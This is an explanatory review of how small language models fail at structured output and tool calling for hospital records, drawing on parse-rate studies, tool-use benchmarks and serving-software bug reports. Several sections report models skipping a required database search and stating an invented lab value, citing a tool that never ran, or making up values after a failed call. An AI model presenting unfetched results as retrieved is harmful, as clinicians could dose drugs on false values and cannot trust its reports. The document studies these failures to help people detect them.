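A record extracted from a hospital note may have dozens of values, and a single missing comma can make all of them unreadable to software. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, measured how often this happens. They gave seven instruction-tuned models just over 100 de-identified notes from a US hospital and asked for the contents in three formats: JSON; XML, which puts each value between named tags; and YAML, which relies on colons and indentation.

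An open request covered all the data in the note, while a targeted request covered only medications, symptoms or demographic details. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a standard parser could read, after a second attempt that looked for a marked block of data inside the answer.

| Model (parameters) | JSON, open | XML, open | YAML, open | JSON, targeted | XML, targeted | YAML, targeted |
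|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 73.8 | 41.1 | 29.9 | 94.4 | 81.6 | 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 83.2 | 43.0 | 52.3 | 99.4 | 94.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 95.3 | 39.3 | 29.0 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 59.8 | 54.2 | 23.4 | 97.8 | 96.9 | 92.2 |
| Mistral (8 billion) | 81.3 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 80.4 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 100.0 | 61.7 | 44.9 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
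| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 98.1 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 97.5 |

The kind of request affected whether parsers could read the output more than the size of the model did. Across all formats and requests, parsers could read 80.9% of outputs from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, 82.6% from those with 8 billion and 90.3% from those with 14 billion. Asking Llama 3.1 for one category instead of everything raised the share of its JSON outputs that parsers could read from 59.8% to 97.8%. When asked for everything in JSON, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did better than both 8-billion-parameter models.

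These rates measure only whether an output was readable, which is the first part of usable accuracy. Neveditsin and colleagues did not check whether the values were right, and they set no schema, so an output with invented field names still counted as readable. A registry that requires particular fields would reject more outputs than the table counts as unreadable.

#### Errors in the output

Many of the JSON errors involved ordinary clinical shorthand. Models wrote `"blood_pressure": 128/68` and `"dose": 300mg` without the required quotation marks around the values, or left out the comma between laboratory results. In XML, they used invalid tag names such as `<24_hour_events>`, which is not allowed because it starts with a digit.

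Some of the YAML errors may not occur on a hospital's own records. The notes in this dataset have placeholders such as `[**Doctor Last Name**]` in place of names, and the asterisk has a special meaning in YAML. Real names would not cause this error. JSON is still the safest of the three formats on this evidence, since it had the highest success rate in almost every comparison.

Other outputs failed because the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. One kept listing "Hepatic dysfunction". Repetition caused 218 of the 221 cases in which the researchers' program could not find a complete block of data to parse. Only Phi-4 had no such cases. Greedy decoding, the only method the researchers tried, may have contributed because it makes no random choices that could break a loop. These failures also add to computing costs, because the model generates about 27 times as many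 tokens as it would for a 300-token answer.

#### Note length and note type

Models failed more often on longer notes, but the overall correlation was weak, partly because the longest notes, discharge summaries, were also the most regular, with standard headings and numbered lists. Discharge summaries averaged about 1,300 words, compared with 490 for nursing notes and 670 for physicians' notes.

Neveditsin and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of note length and note type. If they measured length in words, as they did elsewhere in the paper, an extra 1,000 words reduced the odds of a readable output by about 55%. At the same length, discharge summaries had about 70% higher odds than nursing notes, and physicians' notes had about 20% lower odds. Physicians' notes record vital signs and laboratory results as strings of numbers, units and symbols, which a model can easily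 copy into JSON without the necessary quotation marks. A hospital should therefore test a model on each type of note it plans to process, because good results on discharge summaries may not carry over to daily progress notes.

### Lenient grading and the order of the options

Warner and colleagues wrote a lenient grader for *Medmarks* after strict grading had marked right answers wrong, but this grader can hide format failures. It removes leftover reasoning, ignores capitalisation and punctuation, and searches for the answer near phrases such as "the answer is". It also checks for negation, so that "not C" does not count as choosing C.

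The lenient grader still makes mistakes. It can miss a right answer in the middle of a paragraph, and it marks an answer wrong if the letter is wrong but the text beside it is right. In a hospital, a mismatch like that would be a problem because the receiving program would have to choose between two contradictory values.

Warner and colleagues also found that the order of the options affected the answers. They ran most of the multiple-choice tests three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. Scores generally varied more between runs for small models than for large ones, but some leading models were affected too. On a test of 100 questions, Grok 4's scores varied by 11 points when the order changed and by 2 when it stayed the same. GPT-5.1's scores varied by 5 points when the order changed and by 3 when it didn't.

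Adding a fifth, wrong option to a set of four-option questions also lowered scores, particularly for smaller models. Some decline is expected because guesses are less likely to be right. An extraction prompt that lists the permitted values resembles a multiple-choice question, so it may have the same weakness, although Warner and colleagues did not test this. A hospital can check by reversing the order of the list for a sample of reports and counting how many answers change.

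Large models can also break a format they normally follow. Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a tool for running code, then looked at the questions each model answered correctly without tools but incorrectly with them. For GLM 4.7, 47% of these 219 errors were final answers that the grader could not read.

### What causes the failures

#### Narrow instruction tuning

Hariprasad suggests that models follow formats better if their instruction tuning covered many kinds of request. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, which had the fewest unusable answers overall, went through several stages of such training, while Mistral 7B was trained on a more limited set of public conversations. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison includes only five models and they differ in many other ways. Phi-3 Mini also went through three kinds of instruction training, yet its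 rate of unusable answers ranged from 0.0% on PubMedQA to 10.5% on MedQA.

Hariprasad also proposes that role-play prompts clash with the markers in each model's chat template. This explanation is less convincing because serving software normally adds the same markers to every message, whatever its wording.

#### Medical training

Medical training can make an instruction-tuned model worse at following instructions. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six such models on the same 534,000 medical examples, nearly all questions with answers written by gpt-oss-120b. They then ran IFEval, a general test with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Four of the six models lost 17.6 to 31.4 points, even though all six improved on open-ended medical questions. The models also wrote longer answers after this training, which could hurt them when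 a prompt asks for one word.

The effect of medical tuning depends on whether the original model could already follow instructions. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) removed the parameter changes made by medical tuning and measured how performance changed. The MedQA score of Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha, which came from a base model without instruction tuning, fell from 60.6% to 26.0%, about what guessing among four options would give. The score of MediPhi, which came from a model that already followed instructions, rose slightly, from 59.2% to 62.0%. They also found that models with these changes removed did poorly on instruction-following tests. Medical tuning can therefore teach a base model to answer questions, but it can weaken that ability in a model that is already instruction-tuned.

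*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports no such loss. Its medical models, which the researchers trained on medical text and then merged with other models, scored higher than their base versions on general tests. The paper presents these tests as a check on instruction following, but they consist of school mathematics and multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and everyday situations. None measures whether a model keeps to a required format, so the result does not contradict the losses on IFEval. Before adopting a medically tuned model, a hospital should run it and its general-purpose parent on the same reports and check both sets of output with a strict parser.

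#### Long inputs

Long inputs can cause failures because the model handles long text poorly or because the software cuts off part of the text before the model processes it. *MEDALIGN* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of cutting off text. Clinicians wrote instructions for whole patient records, such as summarising a patient's asthma care, and other clinicians judged the answers. GPT-4 was right 60.1% of the time with 32,000 tokens of the record and 51.8% with 2,000.

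The best open-weight model in the study, Vicuna-13B, could take only 2,000 tokens and was right 35.0% of the time. About 8 of the 25 points between it and GPT-4 therefore came from the shorter context, and the other 17 came from other differences between the models. Both models are now very old, but truncation still occurs when someone sets the context window too small. Ollama's Meditron package allows 2,048 tokens, while the discharge summaries in the JSON study averaged about 2,760. If the instructions are at the end of the prompt and the software cuts that part off, the model never receives them.

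Fleming and colleagues also had GPT-4 process each record in pieces and revise its answer after each one. This raised its accuracy to 65.0%, which suggests that the benefit of access to more of the record outweighed any harm from the additional text.

#### Quantisation

There is little evidence that quantisation causes many format failures. Warner and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 30B-A3B and found almost no loss at 8 bits and a small but consistent loss at 4 bits. For the version without reasoning, the average win rate against other models was 0.532 at both 16 and 8 bits, and 0.525 at 4 bits.

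But their lenient grader would have hidden many format errors, and smaller models may lose more than one with 30 billion parameters. The large drop at 4 bits in Cologne may have had other causes. A hospital can test this by running the same hundred reports through 4-bit and 8-bit versions of one model, with all other settings unchanged, and counting how many outputs its parser accepts.

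## Tool calls that small models omit or get wrong

A model extracting a tumour stage already has the pathology report in its prompt, but a model usually needs a tool call to get a patient's latest blood result from the records system. Small models often omit this call or write it in a form that the program can't run. A badly written call usually causes an error that someone can notice, whereas a model that omits the call may state an invented result.

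### Looking up a creatinine result

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant program for a patient's latest creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes how a program and a model handle such a request, and local serving software follows much the same steps:

1. The harness (the program around the model) sends the doctor's question along with a description of each available tool. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and a schema for its arguments. One tool might be `lab_results`, which takes a patient number, a start date and an end date.
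2. The model writes either an ordinary answer or a tool call. Here it should write a call, because the prompt doesn't contain the result.
3. The call gives the tool's name and its arguments: `{"name": "lab_results", "arguments": {"patient_id": "48213", "start_date": "2026-11-05", "end_date": "2026-12-05"}}`.
4. The harness reads the call and searches the laboratory database. The model has no access to the database itself.
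5. The harness adds the result to the conversation, for example `{"date": "2026-12-03", "test": "creatinine", "value": 2.4, "unit": "mg/dL"}`, and runs the model again.
6. The model writes the final answer: "The latest creatinine is 2.4 mg/dL, from 3 December."

Each step can fail, and most of these failures produce no error message.

| Step | Failure | Example | Error message? |
|---|---|---|---|
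| Tool description | Vague description | Nothing tells the model which date format to use | No |
| Choice to call | Omitted call | The model answers "0.9 mg/dL" without a search | No |
| Choice to call | Needless call | The model searches the database when asked what creatinine is | No |
| Name and arguments | Malformed call | The model calls `get_labs`, which doesn't exist, or leaves out a bracket | Usually |
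| Name and arguments | Wrong argument | The search covers only today, and the last test was two days ago | Often not |
| Execution | Tool failure | The database doesn't respond | Usually |
| Returned result | Ignored result | The database returns 2.4 and the model writes 0.9 | No |
| Final answer | Fabricated result | The search finds nothing and the model gives a value anyway | No |

Tool descriptions also use up part of the context window, because the software inserts them into the prompt. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start and not asking the model for arguments that the program already has. If the doctor has the patient's record open, for example, the program can fill in the patient number.

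### Wrong dates and invented arguments

A model can choose the right tool and still give it the wrong arguments. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the records database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, through tools that included a `lab_results` search like the one above. The study tested six tasks on records from eight patients and ran each prompt ten times. GPT-4.1 never chose the wrong tool or broke the output format. Its errors came from wrong arguments and from misreading what the tools returned.

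One task asked for the white blood cell count closest to the start of a treatment, and the model had to work out which dates to search. Sometimes it searched such a long period that the results exceeded the record limit. At other times it searched only the day treatment started and missed the relevant test. For one patient, five of the ten runs gave a wrong answer.

*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) warns that one malformed search parameter can return an empty result without an error. A doctor might then read "no creatinine on record" for a patient who had the test yesterday.

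Models also tend to invent a value for an argument that the question leaves out, according to a study cited in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures. If a model invents a patient number, the tool could return a real creatinine result from the wrong patient.

### Failures in 1,980 invoice tasks

A January 2026 study by Huang and colleagues measured how often models of different sizes fail to make the tool calls a task requires. The models matched invoices against a payment database in 1,980 synthetic tasks. Half of the tasks included images, which the model had to send to a text-recognition tool. Every task required the model to query the database and then update it.

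The researchers sorted failures into 12 classes by combining the three tools with four types of error:

- *not initialised*: the model made no valid call, either because it left the call out or because it wrote the call incorrectly
- *arguments mismatch*: the call was valid but had wrong arguments
- *error*: the tool received valid arguments but failed when it ran
- *result mismatch*: the tool ran, but its output made a later step fail

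The local models ran in Ollama at 4 bits per parameter and a temperature of zero. The last three columns of the table come from the published error counts, which add up to one error per failed task.

| Model | Success, all tasks | Success, with images | Success, text only | Failures with no valid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 13.9% | 7.2% | 20.7% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 57.3% | 42.1% | 72.5% | 97% |
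| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 96.6% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 95.1% | 96.0% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Functionary, 8 billion | 7.5% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (hosted) | 85.7% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 (hosted) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

Success rose by 43 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters and by another 39 points between 7 and 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse when the task needed a third tool. It failed 573 of the 990 tasks with images, and in 369 of them it made no valid call to the text-recognition tool. A creatinine lookup needs only one call, so a model that fails these office tasks may still often manage it.

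The 3-billion-parameter model mostly failed at the last step. In 1,637 of its 1,704 failed tasks, it made no valid call to update the database. A hospital agent with the same weakness might look up a result correctly and then never file the note the doctor asked for.

#### Omitted and malformed calls

Huang and colleagues inspected 200 cases by hand in which the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models and the 8B Functionary model failed to produce a valid call. In about 68% of these cases, the model wrote ordinary prose instead of a call. In the rest, it wrote a malformed call, with the wrong tool name (such as `database_query` instead of `db_query_tool`), broken JSON, or parameters that the tool didn't have.

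Omissions made up about 89% of the sampled errors from the 3-billion-parameter model and about 55% of those from Functionary. The sample included no model above 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the rarer failures of larger models have the same causes.

In one published example, the 7-billion-parameter model stated that a payment was $1,234.56 without querying the database. The researchers describe this as solving the task conceptually but omitting the operational step. That description is too generous, because the query was meant to find out what the database contained, and the amount, with its consecutive digits, looks like a placeholder.

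#### Limits of the invoice study

The tasks were not clinical, and the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, so newer models of the same size may do better. The study also used only one harness, and the software may have lost some calls that the models did make. This could help explain the poor result for Functionary, a family of models built for tool calls.

Size alone doesn't explain the results. The 72-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 32-billion one, and GPT-4.1 nano did worse than a 14-billion local model. Hosted models also failed in different ways. Calls with wrong arguments accounted for 39 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 44 failures.

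### Skipped calls and ignored results in newer models

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 tasks, divided equally among medicine, finance, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool and 250 are questions the model should answer directly, such as requests to explain a concept.

The simulated tools return values that differ from those a model is likely to have memorised. If the answer contains the memorised value, the model has not used the tool's result. This test is relevant to medicine because the most important results are often unexpected.

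Soni used four labels for failures in tool use:

- *tool skipped*: the model made no valid call that the program could run
- *result ignored*: the model called the right tool, but its answer didn't reflect the returned data
- *output fabricated*: the model called the right tool but added invented details, such as numbers or dates
- *needless call*: the model called a tool for a question that didn't require one

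A rule-based program and two language models each labelled every response, and the majority determined the final label. The table shows 10 of the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four result columns cover the tasks that required a tool, and the last covers the tasks that didn't.

| Model | Correct tool use | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Output fabricated | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
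| Grok 4.3 (hosted) | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 82.68% | 12.08% | 4.43% | 0.81% | 0.80% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 79.33% | 19.87% | 0.67% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (hosted) | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 78.12% | 19.06% | 2.68% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
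| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 70.03% | 26.48% | 2.82% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 65.28% | 28.53% | 5.11% | 1.08% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

Grok 4.3 had the best score, 86.33%, so it failed about one in seven tasks that required a tool. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 more often called the tool but did not use the result.

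Several models that fit on a workstation graphics card matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Soni didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The scores combine all five fields, so they don't show how well any model does in medicine alone. Each task was a single question, so the test doesn't measure failures that build up over a long series of calls.

#### Llama and Qwen at the same size

Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) correctly handled 8.91% of the questions that needed no tool, and Qwen2.5 (72 billion) handled 98.00%. Most of this gap comes from needless calls, which count as failures even if the final answer is right. Llama made such a call on 77.73% of these questions and Qwen on none. Needless calls waste time and computing but are much less dangerous than an invented result.

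Soni calls Llama's behaviour an "Always-Call" pattern, yet the same model skipped almost a quarter of the calls it needed to make. This may be partly because the benchmark also counts a tool as skipped when the model wrote the call as plain text and the system never ran it. As in the invoice study, the largest group of failures therefore includes both calls that the model never attempted and calls that it wrote badly or the software failed to recognise.

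#### When a model should search

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. In one test, models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, with the option to search the web. Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) never searched, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) always did, and gpt-oss-120b searched 30% of the time. In hindsight, the open models would have done best by searching for 51% to 61% of the subjects.

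Mistral's average score was 0.70 out of 1 when it could choose whether to search and 0.83 when the researchers required it to. Deciding when to search is a problem for general-knowledge questions, because a search can make a good answer worse. But no model can learn a patient's latest creatinine from training, so the harness can always require a search for it.

### Malformed calls in very small models

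Models below 2 billion parameters can have trouble writing a tool call even when the prompt names the right tool and lists every argument. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, tested five such models on 100 prompts of this kind, where the models only had to copy the information into JSON. Each model answered every prompt twice, once with greedy decoding and once with random sampling.

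Only 5 of the 1,000 answers were valid JSON as written. After a program removed the surrounding text, 268 contained a correct call. About nine in ten of the remaining answers still could not be parsed. Only one of the five models was a chat version, so much of the problem may come from a lack of instruction tuning, as it did for Meditron-7B.

Success also varied greatly between tools. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got all 20 calculator calls right but failed all 20 weather calls because of formatting errors. A hospital should therefore test each tool separately, since a good average could include a tool that never works.

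Larger models also make invalid tool calls. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a quantised version of Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, tried to use a tool on 27.0% of programming problems but made a valid call on only 8.4%.

### Effects of quantisation on tool calls

All the local models in the invoice study ran at 4 bits, so low precision alone can't explain why the 32-billion-parameter model succeeded and the 3-billion-parameter one failed. Low precision may still make some models worse at calling tools. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of newer models on simulated customer service tasks. For Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, the share of calls to tools outside its list rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits on telecom tasks. Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters rarely made this error at either precision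 (0.38% and 0.47%).

Gemma's overall success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4% because the test allowed ten failed calls per task. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew to 16.7 points. A hospital that checks only whether tasks succeed could miss this damage until it sets a stricter limit on retries.

Quantizing a model below 4 bits can severely reduce the share of tasks it completes. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three local models on weather-related tasks, most of them in Polish. An 11-billion-parameter model completed 71.6% of tasks at 3 bits and 4.5% at 2 bits. Its 64 failures at 2 bits included a group of 37 in which it mostly answered immediately with an invented result.

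The difference between 8-bit and 4-bit versions is less consistent. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, measured how well models recovered from temporary tool failures. On tasks that both versions could complete when no tool failed, the 8-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ranged from 50 points worse than the 4-bit version to 35 points better, depending on the prompt. A hospital that compares versions using only one prompt could therefore wrongly blame quantisation or overlook its effects.

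### Why a skipped call is dangerous in medicine

Suppose the patient's latest creatinine is 2.4 mg/dL, but the model skips the search and writes "The latest creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL." The sentence is fluent and the value is plausible. The database reports no error because the model never queried it, and the harness treats the text as a normal answer.

Doctors use creatinine to estimate how quickly the kidneys clear certain drugs. For a man, the Cockcroft–Gault formula gives clearance in millilitres per minute:

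clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For a 70-year-old man who weighs 70 kg, the two values give:

- invented value: 70 × 70 / (72 × 0.9) = 76 mL/min
- true value: 70 × 70 / (72 × 2.4) = 28 mL/min

The invented value makes his kidneys appear almost three times as effective as they are. A doctor who relied on it could prescribe too much of a drug that the kidneys remove, such as the antibiotic vancomycin.

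A model can cite a tool in its answer without having used it. Soni left GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B out of the main comparison because neither made a clean tool call that the system ran, although the software that reads the calls may have been partly responsible for Mistral's failures. In several cases, the models' answers still began with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible values, and a doctor reading them could not have told whether the tool had run.

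#### Invented values after a failed search

A model can also invent a value after making the correct tool call. When antibiotic data were unavailable at Keio, GPT-4.1 reported that a patient had received ceftriaxone and vancomycin, copying both names from the example in its prompt.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds when a tool returns nothing usable. The researchers made the model call tools in 16 fictional record systems, including one for medical results. In the main analysis of 688 questions, the model misrepresented the failure in 14.1% of its answers, nearly always by presenting a value that the tool hadn't supplied or that was unusable.

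How often the model misrepresented a failed tool call depended mainly on whether the tool reported an error. When it did, the model never misrepresented the failure under the study's standard prompt. The rate was 8.1% when the tool reported success but returned no data, and 45.3% when it returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. The 45.3% figure overstates how often the model made up a believable value, because the researchers also counted answers that simply repeated such a placeholder, which a doctor would notice. Rates were higher for the smaller models tested, including gpt-oss-20b.

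Telling the model in the prompt to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Sethi and colleagues forced the model to make a call every time, so this result doesn't show that the line would catch a skipped call. A model that invents a creatinine value without searching could write "OK" above it, so the harness should check its own log for a completed search before it shows the doctor a result.

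## Tool calls lost in the serving software and the surrounding program

When a local model doesn't look up a creatinine result, the serving software may be at fault. It may have left the tool's description out of the prompt or failed to recognise a correct call. Either way, no search takes place and the doctor gets an answer in prose. A different setting or an update can often fix this.

### From the tool description to the call

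The serving software inserts the description of a tool such as `lab_results` into the prompt as text. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* shows what this text looks like for two models in Ollama. For Mistral Small, Ollama puts the description, as JSON, between two markers just before the user's question. For gpt-oss-20b, it rewrites the description to look like a function definition in code.

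The models also write their calls in different formats. Mistral Small writes a marker and then JSON with the tool's name and arguments. gpt-oss-20b puts the tool's name in the header of a message and writes only the arguments as JSON. A *parser* in the serving software has to recognise each format and copy the call into a structured field, `tool_calls`. If that field is missing, the harness treats the output as the final answer.

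Ollama's parser looks in the model's chat template for the marker that should come before a tool call, according to Ollama's *Streaming responses with tool calling* (2025). If the output starts with JSON and has no marker, the parser tries to read it as a call. If the JSON doesn't match the expected format, Ollama returns it to the program as ordinary text.

| Link | Possible break | What the doctor sees |
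|---|---|---|
| Program to serving software | Someone has turned off tool calling in the program's settings | Prose |
| Serving software to chat template | The template has no place for tool descriptions | Prose or an error |
| Chat template to model | The prompt is too long, and the software cuts part of it | Prose, or an answer to half the question |
| Model to parser | The parser expects a different format | Raw JSON or prose |
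| Parser to harness | The harness rejects the call because of a field name | No answer, or an incomplete one |

Standard status checks may not detect these failures. NVIDIA's *Tool-Calling Reliability for Local Inference* describes a fault in which the user sees a tool call as raw JSON and no tool runs, while the status page and logs look normal. For agents with several tools, NVIDIA recommends vLLM with the parser for the model's family. An administrator has to select the parser when starting the server.

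### One model, 218 or 1,000 successful calls

Faults in serving software can make even a very large model look incapable of using tools. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on 4,000 requests. The model made 1,286 successful tool calls on Moonshot's own service, with no format errors, but only 218 on vLLM.

The engineer found three faults:

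- vLLM left out the marker at the end of the prompt that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model often continued the user's text and did not reply.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- The parser expected a dot in each call's identifier. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and discarded a call that was otherwise valid.

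After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to about 1,000 with the same model parameters. More than 300 calls still failed, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that were unavailable in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this by blocking the names of unavailable tools as the model writes.

Differences between servers persisted in a later model. In November 2025, Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tested Kimi K2 Thinking on several companies' services and on two serving programs, SGLang and vLLM. All the tool calls on Moonshot's service fitted the schema, compared with 95.5% on SGLang and 87.2% on vLLM. A published score for an open-weight model therefore applies only to the server it was tested on, and a hospital using a different server may get a different score.

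### An offline medical agent that called no tools

In *Your LLM Is Ignoring Its Tools*, Alechko describes two days lost to such a fault. Alechko's team was building an agent to find groups of similar patients in medical records from four facilities, on a system with no outside connection. The team ran Llama 4 Maverick in Ollama and connected it to Agent Builder, a harness from the search company Elastic that gave the model tools to list the available data, search it and build a patient group.

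The team typed a research question in Hebrew. The model called no tools and replied with general advice on finding diabetic patients, including a suggestion to check with the data team. The server reported success. The team rewrote the prompt, added examples, wrote "You MUST use tools" and used `tool_choice`, a setting meant to force a tool call, but the model still made none.

Alechko concluded that Ollama had silently removed the tool descriptions because its package for Llama 4 had no template for them. The team switched to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, still in Ollama, and that model called the right tools in the right order. Alechko gives no counts for this comparison.

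#### What Ollama's own pages show

Ollama's documentation and model pages don't fully support this explanation. Ollama's library lists both versions of Llama 4 as supporting tools, and its *deepseek-r1:671b* page lists DeepSeek R1 the same way, though Alechko names both models as unsupported. When a model doesn't support tools, Ollama can return an error. Yadav's *language_models*, a fix for a code editor, stopped the editor from sending tool descriptions to such models because Ollama was rejecting the requests.

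The team may have had an older package. In its *Tool support* announcement, Ollama asks users to check that they have the latest copy of a model, which is harder on a machine with no internet connection. But an old package alone doesn't explain why the server reported success.

The current Llama 4 template on Ollama's *llama4:latest* page suggests another explanation. When a program sends tools, Ollama leaves out the program's own system prompt (its general instructions to the model) and inserts a fixed text that restricts calls to questions that exactly match a tool's purpose. A question about diabetic patients doesn't exactly match a tool that lists databases, so a model could follow the text and answer in prose. If the team had this template, the model would not have received "You MUST use tools" from the system prompt.

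The `tool_choice` setting may also have had no effect. Browning (2025) reported in *fix*, a patch for another program that uses Ollama, that models still called tools when the setting was "none". Alechko was probably right that the cause was outside the model, since rewording the prompt changed nothing and another model worked on the same system. The evidence doesn't show which part of the software was responsible.

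### Testing the connection with one request

Alechko recommends a test that takes about 30 seconds. An engineer bypasses the harness and sends the serving software one request with a simple question and a tool that obviously answers it. In the creatinine example, the engineer would ask for an invented patient's latest result and include the description of `lab_results`. The engineer then checks the response for `tool_calls`.

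| Response | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A structured call in `tool_calls` | The serving software works for this tool | Check the harness |
| An error about tool support | The package has no template for tools | Update the package or change the model |
| A tool call written as text | The parser missed the call, or the model wrote it badly | Check the parser setting |
| Ordinary prose | The description didn't arrive, or the model didn't use it | Inspect the finished prompt |

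A model can receive a tool's description and still reply in plain text, although Alechko treats every such reply as proof that the tools never reached the model. Inspecting the prompt distinguishes the two cases. Ollama's code documentation on pkg.go.dev lists a debugging option, `_debug_render_only`, that returns the finished prompt without running the model. If `lab_results` is missing from the prompt, changing the doctor's question won't help.

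The token count gives a rougher check. Ollama reports how many input tokens it processed, so an engineer can send the same request with and without the tool and compare the counts. If they match, the tool description probably did not reach the model.

A successful test shows only that one short request works. After several tool calls, an agent sends a longer prompt that includes the earlier calls and their results, and two of the three Kimi faults involved this kind of history.

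### A database agent with 39 local models

Even after the parser recognises a call, the harness may refuse it. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in the agent of LibreDB Studio, an open-source program for working with databases to which they all contribute. They tested 39 local models and one hosted model. Over eleven days they recorded 8,199 runs, in which the server refused 14,008 tool calls.

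The six kinds of task included investigating a question, making a query faster and presenting data with a written report. Each model attempted each task five times, for a score out of 30. Every claim in a report had to cite the ID of a database search that the model had run. The server checked these IDs during the run and rejected reports with invalid ones.

Models did best on planning, the one task without tools, with 83.2% of runs successful. They did worst on data analysis, at 38.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of structured objects each task required, since planning needed one database statement and data analysis needed a presented answer and a report with citations.

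#### Four classes of loss

The main analysis covers 2,100 failed runs that had tools available and a record of which model was running, and it sorts them into four classes. Some runs both ran out of time and called no tool, so the table shows the results twice, first counting those runs as timeouts and then as runs with no tool call.

| Class | What happened | Time limit first | No tool first |
|---|---|---|---|
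| Transport | The model used tools and had time left, but delivered no result | 761 (36.2%) | 761 (36.2%) |
| Clock | The run reached a time or turn limit | 542 (25.8%) | 395 (18.8%) |
| Verification | The model filed a report, but the task still counted as unanswered | 434 (20.7%) | 434 (20.7%) |
| Capability | The model used no tool | 363 (17.3%) | 510 (24.3%) |

In 1,590 of the 2,100 losses (75.7%), the model had already used at least one tool. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the set of models, these losses were still the majority in 99.7% of samples. The order of the classes is less certain, because transport was the largest class in only 74.5% of samples.

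The researchers prefer to classify a run as a timeout when it both reached the time limit and made no tool call. They count 231 such runs, although the table implies 147, and report that 225 of the 231 produced no text. A run with no output looks more like a stalled machine than a model that ran normally but did not call a tool.

#### Right values in the wrong fields

The `compose_report` tool accounted for 69.3% of all refusals. Models had to use this tool to file their findings, so a model could do all the searches correctly and still fail at the end.

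For the first ten days, the researchers couldn't see why calls were failing. The server recorded which field was missing but left out what the model had written, to keep model text out of the audit log. When they temporarily saved the rejected calls from two models, several turned out to contain the right information in the wrong place. This call, shortened, recommends an index to speed up a search:

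`{"change": "CREATE INDEX idx_employee_emp_no ON employee(emp_no);", "reason": "...", "evidence": {"correlationId": "772210b6..."}}`

| Information | What the model sent | What the server expected |
|---|---|---|
| Database statement | In `change` | In a separate field, with only the type of change in `change` |
| Explanation | In `reason` | In `rationale` |
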